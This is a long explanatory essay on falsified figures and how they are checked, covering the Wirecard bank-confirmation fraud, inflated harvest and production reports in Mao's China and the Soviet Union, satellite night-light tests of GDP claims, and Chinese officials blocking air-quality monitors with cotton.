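Money in a bank account is a debt that the bank owes its customer, so the bank's own records are the best evidence of the balance. Auditors therefore use a *bank confirmation*. They write to the bank to ask what the client's balance was on the last day of the financial year, then compare the answer with the client's books. International auditing standards require the auditor to control this exchange by sending the request and receiving the reply directly. A careful auditor also looks up the bank's address, because an address supplied by the client might belong to an accomplice.

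Suppose a company claims to have 100 million euros in a bank, and its finance director gives the auditor a bank statement and a letter on the bank's headed paper. He could have made both on an office computer. To check the claim independently, the auditor has to write to the bank's head office and get a reply directly. The director could fake that reply only with help from inside the bank or by intercepting the post.

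A *trustee* holds money on someone else's behalf, usually in an account in the trustee's own name. The company is then not the bank's customer, so the bank may refuse to answer the company's auditor without the trustee's permission. The trustee can confirm the balance in a letter, but the letter is reliable only if the trustee is honest. Even if the bank confirms the balance directly, it may not know whose money it is. A dishonest trustee with a single deposit of 100 million could show it to the auditors of three different clients. The auditor needs evidence of the balance from the bank, the trust agreement to establish ownership, and some reason to believe the trustee is independent of the client.

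Even a genuine confirmation gives the balance on only one date. A company could borrow 100 million for the last day of the year and return it the next morning, so auditors also look at payments in and out around that date.

### Parmalat and Satyam

Two earlier frauds had already shown the risk of letting a client handle the letters between its auditors and its bank. In December 2003 Bank of America said that a document appearing to confirm about 3.95 billion euros in an account was not authentic. The account supposedly belonged to a Cayman Islands subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company. The subsidiary's auditors had written to the bank, but by most accounts they sent the request through Parmalat's own mail and received a forgery on the bank's letterhead.

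In January 2009 Ramalinga Raju, the chairman of the Indian software company Satyam, confessed that about 50 billion rupees of its reported cash, roughly a billion dollars, did not exist. The SEC found in 2011 that Satyam's auditors, Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers, had left the company's management to send the confirmation requests and bring back the replies. The files of both audits contained bank confirmations, so a reviewer who didn't ask how the auditors had obtained them would have thought the cash was well supported.

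### The third-party business

A shop that accepts cards needs an *acquirer*, a licensed company that collects the payments from the card networks and passes them on. Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, partner companies did this work for customers it referred to them and owed it a commission in return. It attributed most of this business to three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. The partners supposedly paid the commissions into trustee accounts, to be held as security in case cardholders demanded refunds.

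Under this arrangement, Wirecard could report profits without any money arriving in its own accounts. Suppose a partner reported 5 billion euros of card payments and Wirecard's share was 2 percent. Wirecard would record 100 million euros of revenue, and the trustee's next letter would show a balance 100 million euros higher. The partner's statement and the trustee's letter would match even if accomplices had written both, just as Madoff's client statements matched his imitation custodian reports.

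Schirp & Partner, lawyers for investors who are suing EY, argue that the balances belonged under "other assets" in the accounts. Wirecard counted them as cash, which did not change its total assets but made the company look better able to pay its debts.

The Financial Times reported after the collapse that from 2016 to 2018 EY had not checked with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. EY has said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties.

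Some of the papers contained mistakes that a reader could have caught without contacting a bank. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* describes one set that Markus Födisch, the presiding judge at the Munich criminal trial, put to Wirecard's former chief accountant. In March 2018 the accountant received confirmations from the Singapore trustee for balances of 660 million euros in December 2017. The trustee had dated them March 2017, nine months before the balances they confirmed. A corrected version arrived the next day with a possible date, but each balance had also changed by millions. Correcting a mistyped year should not change how much money was in an account the previous December. The accountant said that he had not dealt with the details and had no explanation.

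### How the regulator came to act against the critics

The Financial Times first pointed to serious inconsistencies in Wirecard's accounts in April 2015, in a series called "House of Wirecard". AfD's *Sondervotum Wirecard* (2023), the party's dissenting opinion in the German parliament's inquiry, criticises the authorities for not properly following up this series and later articles. In January 2019 the newspaper used internal documents to report on suspected forgery and false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office, and the company's share price fell sharply.

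BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, treated the fall in Wirecard's share price as possible market manipulation. A *short seller* borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price, so he profits from bad news whether or not it is true. Short sellers had attacked Wirecard before, and Munich prosecutors passed on to BaFin a claim from Wirecard that another attack was coming. In February 2019 BaFin banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, which it had never done before for a single company's shares. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several people, including two Financial Times journalists. Prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

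BaFin had some reason to look at the trading, since somebody who learned of a critical article in advance could have profited unfairly. But an article can be accurate even if someone trades on it, and the authorities investigated who had gained from the reports much more vigorously than whether the reports were right. Under the law at the time, a small private panel examined companies' accounts first. BaFin could take over if it seriously doubted the panel's work or if a company refused to cooperate. It asked the panel to look at Wirecard and waited. Meanwhile, the ban gave investors the impression that the regulator saw the critics as the problem.

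A nine-month parliamentary inquiry ended in June 2021. The title of Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021) indicates that the blame extended beyond the regulator, BaFin, to the auditor and the minister responsible for BaFin.

### KPMG's special audit

In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's third-party business was invented. The company hired KPMG, a rival of EY, to investigate, and expected to be cleared. But Banking Day's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation* reports that management tried to delay the review.

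KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) is dated 27 April. Early the next morning, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting and nothing that would require changes to its 2016 to 2018 accounts. The announcement did not reassure investors. *Wirecard shares crash 26% after critical KPMG audit* (Busvine, 2020) reported that Wirecard had not given KPMG enough documents to address all of the newspaper's allegations.

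Both descriptions could be true, because an investigator who does not receive the bank's records cannot find anything incriminating in them. A few days later Wirecard went further. In Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), the company claimed that the existence and amount of the third-party revenue had been "verified", and listed what KPMG had been given:

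- contracts, conditions, invoices, statements of account and annual financial statements
- balance confirmations from the partners and the trustees

All of these documents could have come from Wirecard and its accomplices. KPMG had not received confirmations or account statements from the bank that ran the trust accounts, according to its report as quoted by Schirp & Partner.

### The banks' answer

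By this time the money was supposedly in the Philippines. Wirecard had changed trustees at the end of 2019, and the new trustee's papers showed accounts at two of the country's large banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. While auditing the 2019 financial statements, EY contacted the banks directly, and they replied that the documents were false. On 16 and 17 June 2020, EY notified BaFin that it had received incorrect balance confirmations for 1.9 billion euros.

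On 18 June Wirecard said that EY could not find enough evidence of the money, about a quarter of the company's total assets. Both banks then said publicly that Wirecard was not their customer, and BDO said that someone had forged its officers' signatures. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the 1.9 billion probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. According to Kurier, all the financial documents about the trustee accounts were forged.

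The banks' answer settled within days a question that the newspaper's reporting and six months of special auditing had left open. A letter to the bank in Singapore in 2016 might not have worked as quickly, because the bank might have cited the trustee's confidentiality or an accomplice might have answered. But even from a refusal, EY would have learned that its evidence for the cash came only from the trustee and the client.

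### Markus Braun's defence

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been in custody since July 2020 and on trial in Munich since December 2022. Prosecutors accuse him and two other former managers of inventing revenue for years so that banks would keep lending to a company that was losing money. They put the damage at 3 billion euros. Kurier reports that the judges are using a figure of at least 747 million euros for sentencing.

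Braun denies all the charges. He says the third-party business was real, that he firmly believed the money existed, and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. He names Jan Marsalek, the board member responsible for the Asian business, who fled in 2020, and his co-defendant Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's operations in Dubai. Söller reports in *Wirecard-Prozess* that the defence also relies on the failure of BaFin and EY to notice the fraud, since if professional checkers believed the balances, Braun could have believed them too.

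The forged confirmations do not by themselves refute him, because thieves who emptied the trustee accounts would have needed forgeries as much as people who invented the business. Evidence of the payments would be more informative, because a real business would have left traces with shops, card networks and banks even if someone later stole the profits. Michael Jaffé, the insolvency administrator, has found no sign that the money ever existed. Födisch said in September 2026 that the court had seen no indication that the third-party business was genuine or that anyone had embezzled its profits, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

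Bellenhaus has confirmed the prosecution's account on all essential points. His testimony calls for caution because he can expect a lighter sentence for confessing, but Jaffé's findings do not rest on it alone. The third defendant, the former chief accountant, denies taking part. onvista's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) reported that in November, when Födisch's court again called Braun's account inconsistent, Braun replied that he was not putting forward theories at all.

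The judges have repeatedly told Braun that they do not believe him, but they have not yet given a verdict. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reported in early December 2026 that the judges planned to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, after closing speeches and a full day for Braun's last statement. Reports from the trial give the missing amount as 1.7 billion euros, less than the figure Wirecard announced in 2020.

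### The claims against EY

Investors have focused on EY because it can pay, while they expect to recover little from Braun. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a Munich court's decision that investors could not pursue EY in the *model case*, a procedure that settles questions common to many investors' lawsuits. According to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026), the Munich court reasoned that the model case covers false information given to the capital market, and that Wirecard's management, not EY, published the accounts, including EY's approval of them. The Federal Court of Justice did not decide whether EY had audited the accounts properly.

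Investors can still sue EY separately. In *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, lawyers for the lead claimant, welcomed the ruling because suspended lawsuits can now resume. Investors who had only registered a claim have three months to file a lawsuit. The lawyers acknowledge that the court considers EY liable only for intentional and immoral harm, which is much harder to prove than carelessness, but they believe they can prove it. Radomsky, however, writes in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre* that this and another recent ruling have greatly reduced shareholders' hopes of compensation.

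Jaffé sued EY separately in Stuttgart in December 2023 for 1.5 billion euros. BR24's *Klagen gegen EY im Wirecard-Bilanzskandal eingereicht* (2023) reports that he accuses the firm of violating its duties repeatedly, seriously and knowingly. In the same week a shareholders' association filed a claim in Munich for more than 700 million euros on behalf of about 13,000 investors.

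## Inflated harvests in China and the Soviet Union

EY learned the truth about Wirecard's cash from two banks that gained nothing from the lie. In a centrally planned economy, an auditor might struggle to find a source with nothing to gain from a false figure. A farm, its district and its province all report on the same harvest, and officials at each level look better if the figure is high. During China's Great Leap Forward, inflated harvest reports encouraged the state to take food from villagers who then starved. In the Soviet Union, managers and officials worked together to certify meat, potatoes and cotton that did not exist.

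### How reported yields rose

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years. Growing cities needed grain, so the Communist Party set very high harvest targets. Each level of government passed its target down to the next, often adding a safety margin. After the harvest, the same officials passed reports back up.

Local leaders also competed with one another. Newspapers celebrated record yields as "satellites", after the Soviet Sputnik, and when one county reported a record, another soon claimed a higher one. A commune leader who reported an ordinary harvest looked lazy or even disloyal by comparison. In 1957 the party had branded hundreds of thousands of people "rightists", often for mild criticism. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about his worries over the Leap. Mao dismissed him, and the party began another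 campaign against doubters.

China's government at first claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958. It cut the figure to 250 million in August 1959, and its later statistics give 200 million. An exaggeration of this size doesn't require anyone to tell an enormous lie. If officials at four levels had each added 17 percent to the figure they received, 200 million tonnes would have become 375 million:

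200 × 1.17 × 1.17 × 1.17 × 1.17 ≈ 375

Officials inflated harvest figures by very different amounts, some of them enormously. In September 1958, newspapers reported that Huanjiang county, in the southern region of Guangxi, had harvested about 65 tonnes of rice from one *mu* (a fifteenth of a hectare). An ordinary *mu* yielded a few hundred kilograms at best.

Huanjiang's villagers had dug up nearly ripe rice from many other fields and packed it into one. Officials elsewhere prepared fields in the same way for important visitors. Mao's doctor, Li Zhisui, wrote in his memoirs that a member of Mao's staff told him peasants in Hubei province had moved rice plants to the side of the railway before Mao's train passed. According to the staff member, they had planted the rice so densely that it needed electric fans to keep it from rotting.

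These officials staged the scene that visitors inspected, as the contractor did with the pipe of diesel under the filler cap. The rice was real, and a visitor who counted the plants in front of him would have counted correctly. He would have discovered the trick only by walking to a field his hosts had not chosen or by weighing the grain in the county's stores.

### From a false report to a grain quota

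A false harvest report harms the food supply only when somebody acts on it. In China, the state bought a share of each harvest at low prices it set, and officials used reported or expected output to decide how much to demand.

Suppose that a commune harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain and the state takes 30 percent. With an honest report the state takes 300 tonnes, and the villagers keep 700. If the commune's leaders report 2,000 tonnes, 30 percent comes to 600. The collectors still believe they are taking less than a third of the crop, but they are taking 60 percent of it, and the villagers keep 400 tonnes. If 2,000 people live there, each has 200 kilograms for the year instead of 350, and some of that must serve as seed. In general:

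share of the real crop taken = official share × (reported harvest / real harvest)

In 1958, the reported harvest was almost 1.9 times the real one, so an official share of 30 percent would have taken about 56 percent of the real crop. China's later statistics show that the state actually bought about 59 million tonnes nationally that year, or 29 percent of the real crop. In 1959, the harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, and the state bought about 67 million, or 40 percent, and sold some of it back to villages. Nationally, then, the state's demands rose as the harvest fell, but it did not simply take the official share of reported harvests. The burden varied greatly from place to place.

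Collectors who found less grain in a village than its leaders had reported could conclude either that the report was false or that the villagers had hidden the rest. Officials who had passed the report on had good reason to prefer the second explanation, and in early 1959 the party ran campaigns to search for hidden grain. Some villagers really were hiding food, which made the explanation believable. Officials treated the shortage as evidence of theft when it should have exposed the false report.

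### What economists found about the famine

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in rural areas. They compared the food that villages kept with what people needed and found that, on average, rural areas kept enough to prevent a severe famine if everyone had shared it equally. Death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. An earlier draft, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), found that in normal years regions with more food had fewer deaths.

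Their explanation is that the state's purchasing was "inflexible and progressive". It was inflexible because quotas could not adjust to the current harvest. The published version, *Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explains that it was progressive because the state took larger shares of expected output from more productive regions.

An invented example shows how the two features together could reverse the usual pattern. Two villages of equal population each need 160 tonnes of grain to survive the year. The state expects the usual harvests and sets quotas that would leave each village with 230 tonnes. Then bad weather cuts both harvests by a fifth.

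| | Productive village | Poor village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 tonnes | 250 tonnes |
| Quota | 170 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Actual harvest | 320 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Grain left | 150 tonnes | 180 tonnes |

Between them the villages have 330 tonnes and need only 320, but people in the productive village starve.

A quota based on an honest forecast does the same damage when the harvest fails. False reports could have made the damage worse by raising the forecast. The pattern that Meng and colleagues found therefore supports the view that the quotas helped cause the famine, but it does not show how many deaths resulted from exaggerated harvest reports.

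Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, studied the officials who enforced the quotas by comparing provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, the rank below. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, explains why rank might matter. Only the Politburo, with about 20 people, stood above the full members, and most of its members had fought alongside Mao before 1949. A full member without that history had little hope of rising further, but an alternate member could still become a full one and so had more reason to impress Mao.

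Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members handed over about 3 percent more excess grain, which they linked to roughly 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people. They attributed almost 17 percent of the excess death rate to political rank alone. The editors of *American Political Science Review*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023). They wrote that possible errors, including wrongly described statistical models and wrongly calculated indicators, may make the study's core findings unreliable. The researchers told the journal that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can repeat the analysis from them.

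Kung, one of the two researchers, returned to the question with a different design in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014). He compared leaders who ranked just above the line between alternate and full membership with those just below it. These leaders should be similar in most other respects, so a sudden difference in grain purchases at the line is more likely to come from rank itself. Kung found a particularly large difference there. His study is more careful about cause and effect than the first, but he also co-wrote that one, so this is not independent confirmation. Both studies measured how much grain officials delivered, not how far they exaggerated the harvest. They therefore support only one part of the account of false reports, the idea that ambitious officials took too much from villages.

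### How Soviet managers met the plan on paper

Soviet factories and farms had to meet quotas known as "the plan". If a factory's monthly output fell one percentage point short, its director typically lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary. Managers therefore often reported goods they had not produced. This was so common that Russian has a word for the fictional additions, *pripiski*. Harrison studied the practice in *Forging Success* (2009), using court and Communist Party records from 1943 to 1962.

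Unlike Madoff, a manager who invented output was supposed to deliver it to a buyer, who needed the goods to meet his own plan and would notice at once if they didn't arrive. The manager could avoid this problem by meeting the quota from secret reserves. Otherwise, he had to rely on the buyer's silence or inattention. Harrison sorted the cases by how managers dealt with this risk.

| Method | Example | Whose silence it needed |
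|---|---|---|
| Using hidden reserves | In 1958 an Uzbek cotton farm grew cotton on undeclared land, which made its yield per hectare look higher | The farm's own staff |
| Borrowing from next month | In 1943 a tank factory reported its August plan complete on 31 August and finished it on 15 September | Staff and the buyer |
| Delivering poor goods | In 1960 officials in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, although they lacked floors or heating and some had no roof | Staff, and a buyer who did not look or complain |
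| Making the buyer a partner | In 1958 farms north of Moscow bought butter and other dairy products from city shops and sold them to the state again | Staff, buyers and local leaders |

The tank factory's trick worked for only a few weeks. The factory had spent the first half of September finishing August's tanks, so it ended the month 44 percent short of its plan, and the provincial party told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October he reported that September's plan was complete, but the factory did not finish it until 15 October. Meanwhile the minister had awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. The workers knew that they had not earned it, and Harrison thinks their grumbling probably exposed the scheme.

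Records were much more convincing when farms worked with their buyers. In November 1960 Ukraine was short of potatoes, and the government let farms meet the plan with certificates for potatoes that they would store and deliver in the spring. In the district of Ovruch, the state's purchasing office gave farms certificates for 2,000 tons and paid them 340 roubles a ton. Each farm agreed to pay back the retail price of 700 roubles a ton if it failed to deliver. No potatoes were available in the spring, so the farms, which had received 680,000 roubles, paid back 1.4 million and lost 720,000.

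The farms' records, however, showed that they had sold 2,000 tons, and the purchasing office's records showed that it had bought that amount and resold it at the normal profit. An auditor who compared the two sets of records would have found matching quantities and real payments. The fraud was visible only in places he had no reason to examine together, such as the farms' shrinking bank balances and the empty shops in eastern Ukraine.

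The Ovruch officials' certificates were genuine documents from the proper state office, unlike Wirecard's forgeries. An auditor who wrote to that office to confirm the certificates would have reached the people who planned the scheme.

### The Ryazan meat affair

In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965. Yearly meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of Ryazan province near Moscow, promised to triple his province's deliveries in 1959. Khrushchev publicly praised the promise, and leaders of other provinces felt obliged to make similar ones.

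Ryazan's farms slaughtered large numbers of animals, including horses, and counted meat they would deliver later as already delivered. They also bought meat in other provinces and sold it to the state a second time. One province could do this for a while, but they could not all do it at once. As more provinces joined in, the same meat circulated between them faster and faster, and officials counted it each time.

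Ryazan announced at the end of 1959 that it had kept its promise. By then the farms had used up animals they needed for the following year, and had bought meat at shop prices and sold it back to the state for less. Figures from the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, which Harrison quotes, show that in October 1960 the province's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and owed 350 million. Many farms could not pay their workers, who stopped coming to work.

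The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders fell into disgrace, and a few went on trial. In May the government introduced prison sentences of up to three years for false accounting. The affair damaged Khrushchev, and Leonid Brezhnev mentioned it in his notes for the speech that led to Khrushchev's removal in 1964.

Harrison argues that, once Khrushchev had made an impossible demand, lying was better than trying to meet it honestly. Larionov could have cheated less only by slaughtering more animals, which would have left people with even less meat later. No animal had to be slaughtered for meat that existed only on paper, whereas in China, false reports of grain led collectors to demand real grain. This difference explains why one false report can do much more damage than another of the same size. But Harrison treats the demand as fixed, and Ryazan's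 apparent success helped persuade other provinces that it could be met.

The two countries also differed in how far officials exaggerated. In the 16 Soviet cases where Harrison could find the figure, every false claim was at least 100 percent of the plan, and half were no more than 100.9 percent. A Soviet manager who reported a large surplus could expect a higher quota the next year, so he usually lied just enough to collect his bonus. But Larionov, like the Chinese county leaders, was competing to be first, so he had a reason to claim far more.

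### How often managers were caught

Managers' chances of punishment depended heavily on the year. In July 1946 a secret decree ordered the courts to be tougher on false plan reports, and they held 160 trials between that October and June 1947. They convicted 242 of the 249 people charged by January 1947 and sentenced four to death. The campaign was still small compared with one against bribery, which led to more than 5,000 sentences in 1947 alone. By that summer, trials for false plan reports had almost stopped.

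In other years the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members, handled the cases that reached Moscow. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain only 101 complaints of plan fraud, and its investigators upheld 88. The frauds covered 22 percent of the plan on average and lasted nearly eight months. Still, about four out of five cases ended with a move to another job or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in about one in seven.

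The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of farms and factories, so fewer than five cases a year cannot be close to the full number. Former Soviet officials told Western researchers that small exaggerations were routine. To illustrate how few of these might have been detected, Harrison used surveys in which 2 percent of scientists admitted fabricating data and 34 percent admitted lesser misconduct. If Soviet managers cheated at similar rates and the authorities recorded a third of major frauds, the authorities would have recorded about one minor fraud in a thousand. Both conditions are assumptions, and the true rate is unknown.

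Harrison also examined how many people each case involved. Many trials had one or two defendants and some had six or more, but few had between three and five. He infers that groups of moderate size were best at avoiding detection. One or two people could not vouch for a false delivery at every stage, while a large group was likely to include somebody who would talk. But moderate groups may just have been less common. Harrison's statistical test shows that the sizes do not follow a particular smooth distribution, but that result is consistent with either explanation.

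Superiors had little desire to uncover false reports. A provincial party leader took credit when his factories met the plan, so the leaders in the tank factory's province helped it hide its delay. The state had also invested in its managers and could not easily replace them. In 1961 the control commission admitted that it had received warnings about false farm reports but had not given them enough attention. The number of cases in its files had peaked in 1960.

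### The Uzbek cotton affair

The best-known later case came from Uzbekistan, which grew most of the Soviet Union's cotton. Sharof Rashidov led the republic's Communist Party from 1959 until he died in 1983. Moscow kept asking for more cotton and Uzbek officials reported delivering it, but by the late 1970s a substantial part of the reported harvest did not exist.

Investigators described a chain of bribes that followed the cotton's supposed journey:

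1. A farm chairman who was short of his quota paid the managers of a collection point or processing plant to sign for cotton that he had not brought.
2. The plant then had to explain why it had less cotton than its receipts showed. It could record the difference as waste, or claim to have sent the cotton on to a textile mill.
3. Managers at some mills, many of them in Russia, took money to sign for railway wagons that arrived partly empty or full of poor material.
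4. District and regional officials took their share and reported that their areas had met the plan.

At each handover, one side should have complained about the missing cotton, but both had been paid to sign. Moscow received a complete set of receipts and paid for the whole amount. To find the shortfall, someone outside the chain would have had to weigh the wagons or compare a mill's receipts with the cloth it made.

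Investigations began in 1983 and continued for most of the decade. Thousands of officials lost their jobs, and Brezhnev's son-in-law, Yuri Churbanov, went to prison for taking bribes. Prosecutors estimated that the state had paid for several million tonnes of missing cotton. Their figures deserve some caution, because the leading investigators were later accused of forcing confessions, and many Uzbeks came to see the affair as an attack by Moscow on their republic.

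### Checking growth figures with light from space

National statisticians can face the same pressure as farm managers. The Becker Friedman Institute paper *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* reports that the Soviet state executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unwelcome. It also reports that Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, allegedly admitted that the country's figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, were unreliable.

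Satellite images of lights at night provide a separate check on official growth figures. Streets, homes and factories generally give off more light as an economy grows, and a government cannot easily alter what another country's satellite records. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares democracies with autocracies by combining official GDP figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with images from American military weather satellites. It grades governments by a widely used index of political freedom.

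Martinez estimated how much reported GDP tends to rise when night-time light rises by a given percentage, and tested whether that number was larger in autocracies. He did not try to calculate each country's true GDP from its lights. For example, light might grow by 10 percent in both a democracy and an autocracy, while the democracy reports economic growth of 3 percent and the autocracy reports slightly more than 4 percent. If the extra light reflects the same real growth in both, the autocracy has probably exaggerated.

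Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. This difference compounds. After 20 years of 2 percent growth, an economy is 49 percent larger, but the official figures would show growth of 70 percent.

The method assumes that light and real output are related in the same way under both kinds of government. But an autocracy might have industries that produce more value with less light, or might bring electricity to villages at a different stage of development. Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, a draft of the study, tested for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistical offices, and found that they did not explain the gap, though there could always be other factors that were not tested.

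His stronger evidence is that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, in years of low growth and before elections. It also grew after countries became too rich to qualify for foreign aid and no longer had a reason to look poor. Differences in how countries use electric light could produce this pattern only if they changed at the same times.

The satellite images also have faults. Their sensors blur light across neighbouring areas, record bright city centres no more strongly than dimmer suburbs, and differ from one satellite to the next. *Lost in Translation?* (Gibson, Alimi and Boe-Gibson, 2025), a review of economists' work with night-time light, notes that they often treat each measurement as covering about one square kilometre, when the older sensor's measurements covered about 25. More than two-fifths of the economics papers reviewed cited nothing from the journals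 of remote sensing, the field that studies such images.

Blurring matters most in studies of small areas, since light that spills out of a town usually stays within the same country. A more serious problem for Martinez's comparison is that the errors might differ between democracies and autocracies. Random errors in the light data make the link between light and GDP look weaker than it is. If the data were less accurate for democracies, reported GDP would seem to rise less with light there, and autocracies would appear to exaggerate even if nobody had lied.

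Other researchers have used night-time light to look for the causes of exaggeration. Prabakaran and Ashyrov found that more corruption went with more overstated GDP in post-Communist countries between 1996 and 2020. *Governments manipulate official statistics* (2024) reports less manipulation in democracies and open economies, and more in countries with decentralised government. The last result fits China and the Soviet Union, where local officials supplied the figures. The study unexpectedly found no effect of press freedom. It counts the difference between official GDP and the GDP predicted from light as manipulation, so it could wrongly classify an honest country with unusual lighting.

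## Pollution figures from blocked monitors and paid auditors

Unlike satellites, air-quality monitors are within reach of city officials. In early 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an blocked monitors' intakes with cotton. Economists have looked for faked pollution figures in data from more than a hundred Chinese cities. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested a way to make factory auditors report honestly.

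### Cotton in the monitors of Xi'an

The monitoring station in Xi'an's Chang'an district measured PM10 and PM2.5, airborne particles less than 10 and 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. It sent its readings every hour to a national centre, which published them live. The environment ministry had hired a company from Wuhan to maintain the station, and nobody else could enter without permission.

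On 4 February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building. According to InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law, the head of the district's monitoring unit used the move to get a key and memorise the password. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) names him as Li Sen. He stuffed cotton into the samplers 12 times between 5 February and 6 March, and three subordinates did so another 12 times. The article gives a total of 28 without explaining the other four. Investigators later found ten cotton face masks in Li's office, five of them cut into pieces.

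Li told the court that his superior, He Limin, had ordered staff "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". When the director first pressed him about pollution in April 2015, Li sent a photograph of a sampler and explained how to tamper with it.

The cotton obstructed the flow of air into the samplers. The instruments behind it still worked, but they measured only the air that got through. Other stations nearby were measuring the same city's air without cotton, and the court compared their PM10 readings with those from Chang'an, here in micrograms per cubic metre:

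| Time | Chang'an station | Average of nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. | 361 | 316 |
| 5 March, 10 p.m. | 213 | 361 |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. | 188 | 318 |
| 6 March, 5 p.m. | 426 | 310 |
| 6 March, 7 p.m. | 309 | 304 |

The reading of 213 looked strange only because pollution had risen everywhere else that evening. The national centre noticed the low figures during an audit on 5 March. On 7 and 9 March two of the subordinates went back to delete surveillance footage, but by then the investigation didn't depend on it.

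Officials in another Xi'an district, Yanliang, made a similar mistake. One of them carried two samplers out of view of the security cameras and put cotton balls in them. Two days later the station recorded about 15 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, while other sites in the district recorded more than four times as much. The comparison revealed the tampering because the officials had blocked only one site. If they had blocked every site equally, the ministry would have had to compare Yanliang with its neighbours.

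The ministry had already used Chang'an's false data in its ranking of 74 cities, which it sent to China's cabinet. In June 2017 the court sentenced Li to 22 months in prison, the director to 19, and the three subordinates to 15 or 16. The director had argued that he merely went along with the tampering.

The court convicted all five of disrupting a computer system, and China's highest court made the judgment a model for other cases. Some legal scholars disagree. *Criminal Law Qualitative Analysis of Interference Sampling Behavior in Environmental Monitoring* argues that the offence requires a computer system to stop running normally, whereas blocking a sampler only prevents the system from achieving its purpose. By this reasoning, the computers in Xi'an ran normally but processed false information.

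### Readings just below a limit

Before China automated its monitoring, researchers had fewer outside measurements to compare with a city's figures, so some looked for signs of faking in the figures themselves. One sign is many readings just below a limit and very few just above it.

Chinese cities had a strong reason to stay below one particular limit. In the 2000s the government counted "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index did not exceed 100. From 2006 to 2010, air quality was worth up to 20 points in a city's environmental grade. A city with automatic monitors scored nothing if fewer than 30 percent of its days were blue-sky days and full marks above 85 percent. In between, where p is the percentage of blue-sky days, the formula was:

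points = 20 × (p − 30) / 55

Each blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point. A day with pollution just above the limit earned nothing, so officials could gain the most from a small lie on those days.

The invented example below shows how such lies would appear in the data. The limit is 150 micrograms, and the table lists the number of days each of four cities reported a reading in each range.

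| Reported reading | Honest city | City that moves near misses below the limit | City that closes factories on bad days | City that subtracts 10 from every reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121–130 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| 131–140 | 13 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| 141–150 | 12 | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| 151–160 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 161–170 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 171–180 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 |

In the honest city, the counts fall gradually. When officials change readings just over the limit to just under it, the counts drop suddenly at 150, from 20 days to 3. Closing factories also produces more readings below the limit, but it does so by making the air cleaner. The counts still fall gradually, because wind and weather prevent anyone from controlling a whole city's air precisely enough to reach exactly 149. The city that subtracts 10 from every reading also shows no suspicious drop, even though its figures are false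 every day.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, applied this idea to confidential daily data from 113 Chinese cities for 2001 to 2010. For each city they estimated how common readings were immediately on either side of the limit and calculated:

θ = ln(frequency just above) − ln(frequency just below)

A θ well below zero suggests faking. With the table's ranges as a rough substitute, θ is −0.09 for the honest city and −1.90 for the city that moves near misses. Ghanem and Zhang used concentrations of each pollutant rather than the published index because the index's formula can itself create jumps.

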